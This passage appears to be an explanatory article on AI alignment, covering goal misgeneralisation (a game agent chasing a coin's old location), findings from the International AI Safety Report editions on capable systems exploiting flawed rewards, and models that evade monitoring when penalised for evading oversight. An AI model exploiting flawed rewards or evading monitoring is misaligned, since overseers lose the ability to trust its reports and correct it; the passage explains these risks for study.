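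Better feedback would not rule out goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that it can happen even when the specification is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. An assistant rewarded only for true answers could similarly learn to repeat what a trusted source says, and nobody would notice the difference until the source was wrong.

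### Does misspecification get worse with capability?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the evidence mixed on whether goal misspecification would become easier or harder to address as systems became more capable. The 2026 edition is more pessimistic, reporting early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback by finding unwanted behaviours that it mistakenly rewards. It also says it is unclear whether existing research will be enough to deal with misalignment.

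This is a smaller change than it may seem. The 2025 edition addressed how hard the problem would be to solve, whereas the newer evidence is about how often systems exploit a flawed reward. More frequent exploitation doesn't necessarily make the problem harder to solve, because capable systems can also help people find flaws, as the critic did in debate training. AISI also found no clear trend in cheating across developers, which is another reason for caution.

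The 2026 edition also reports that penalising attempts to evade oversight can produce models that evade the monitoring instead. It mentions a possible remedy: systems without goals of their own, like the proposed Scientist AI, could serve as an extra check on AI agents. People would then have a second source of information about an agent's plans and would not have to rely on the agent to report its own faults.
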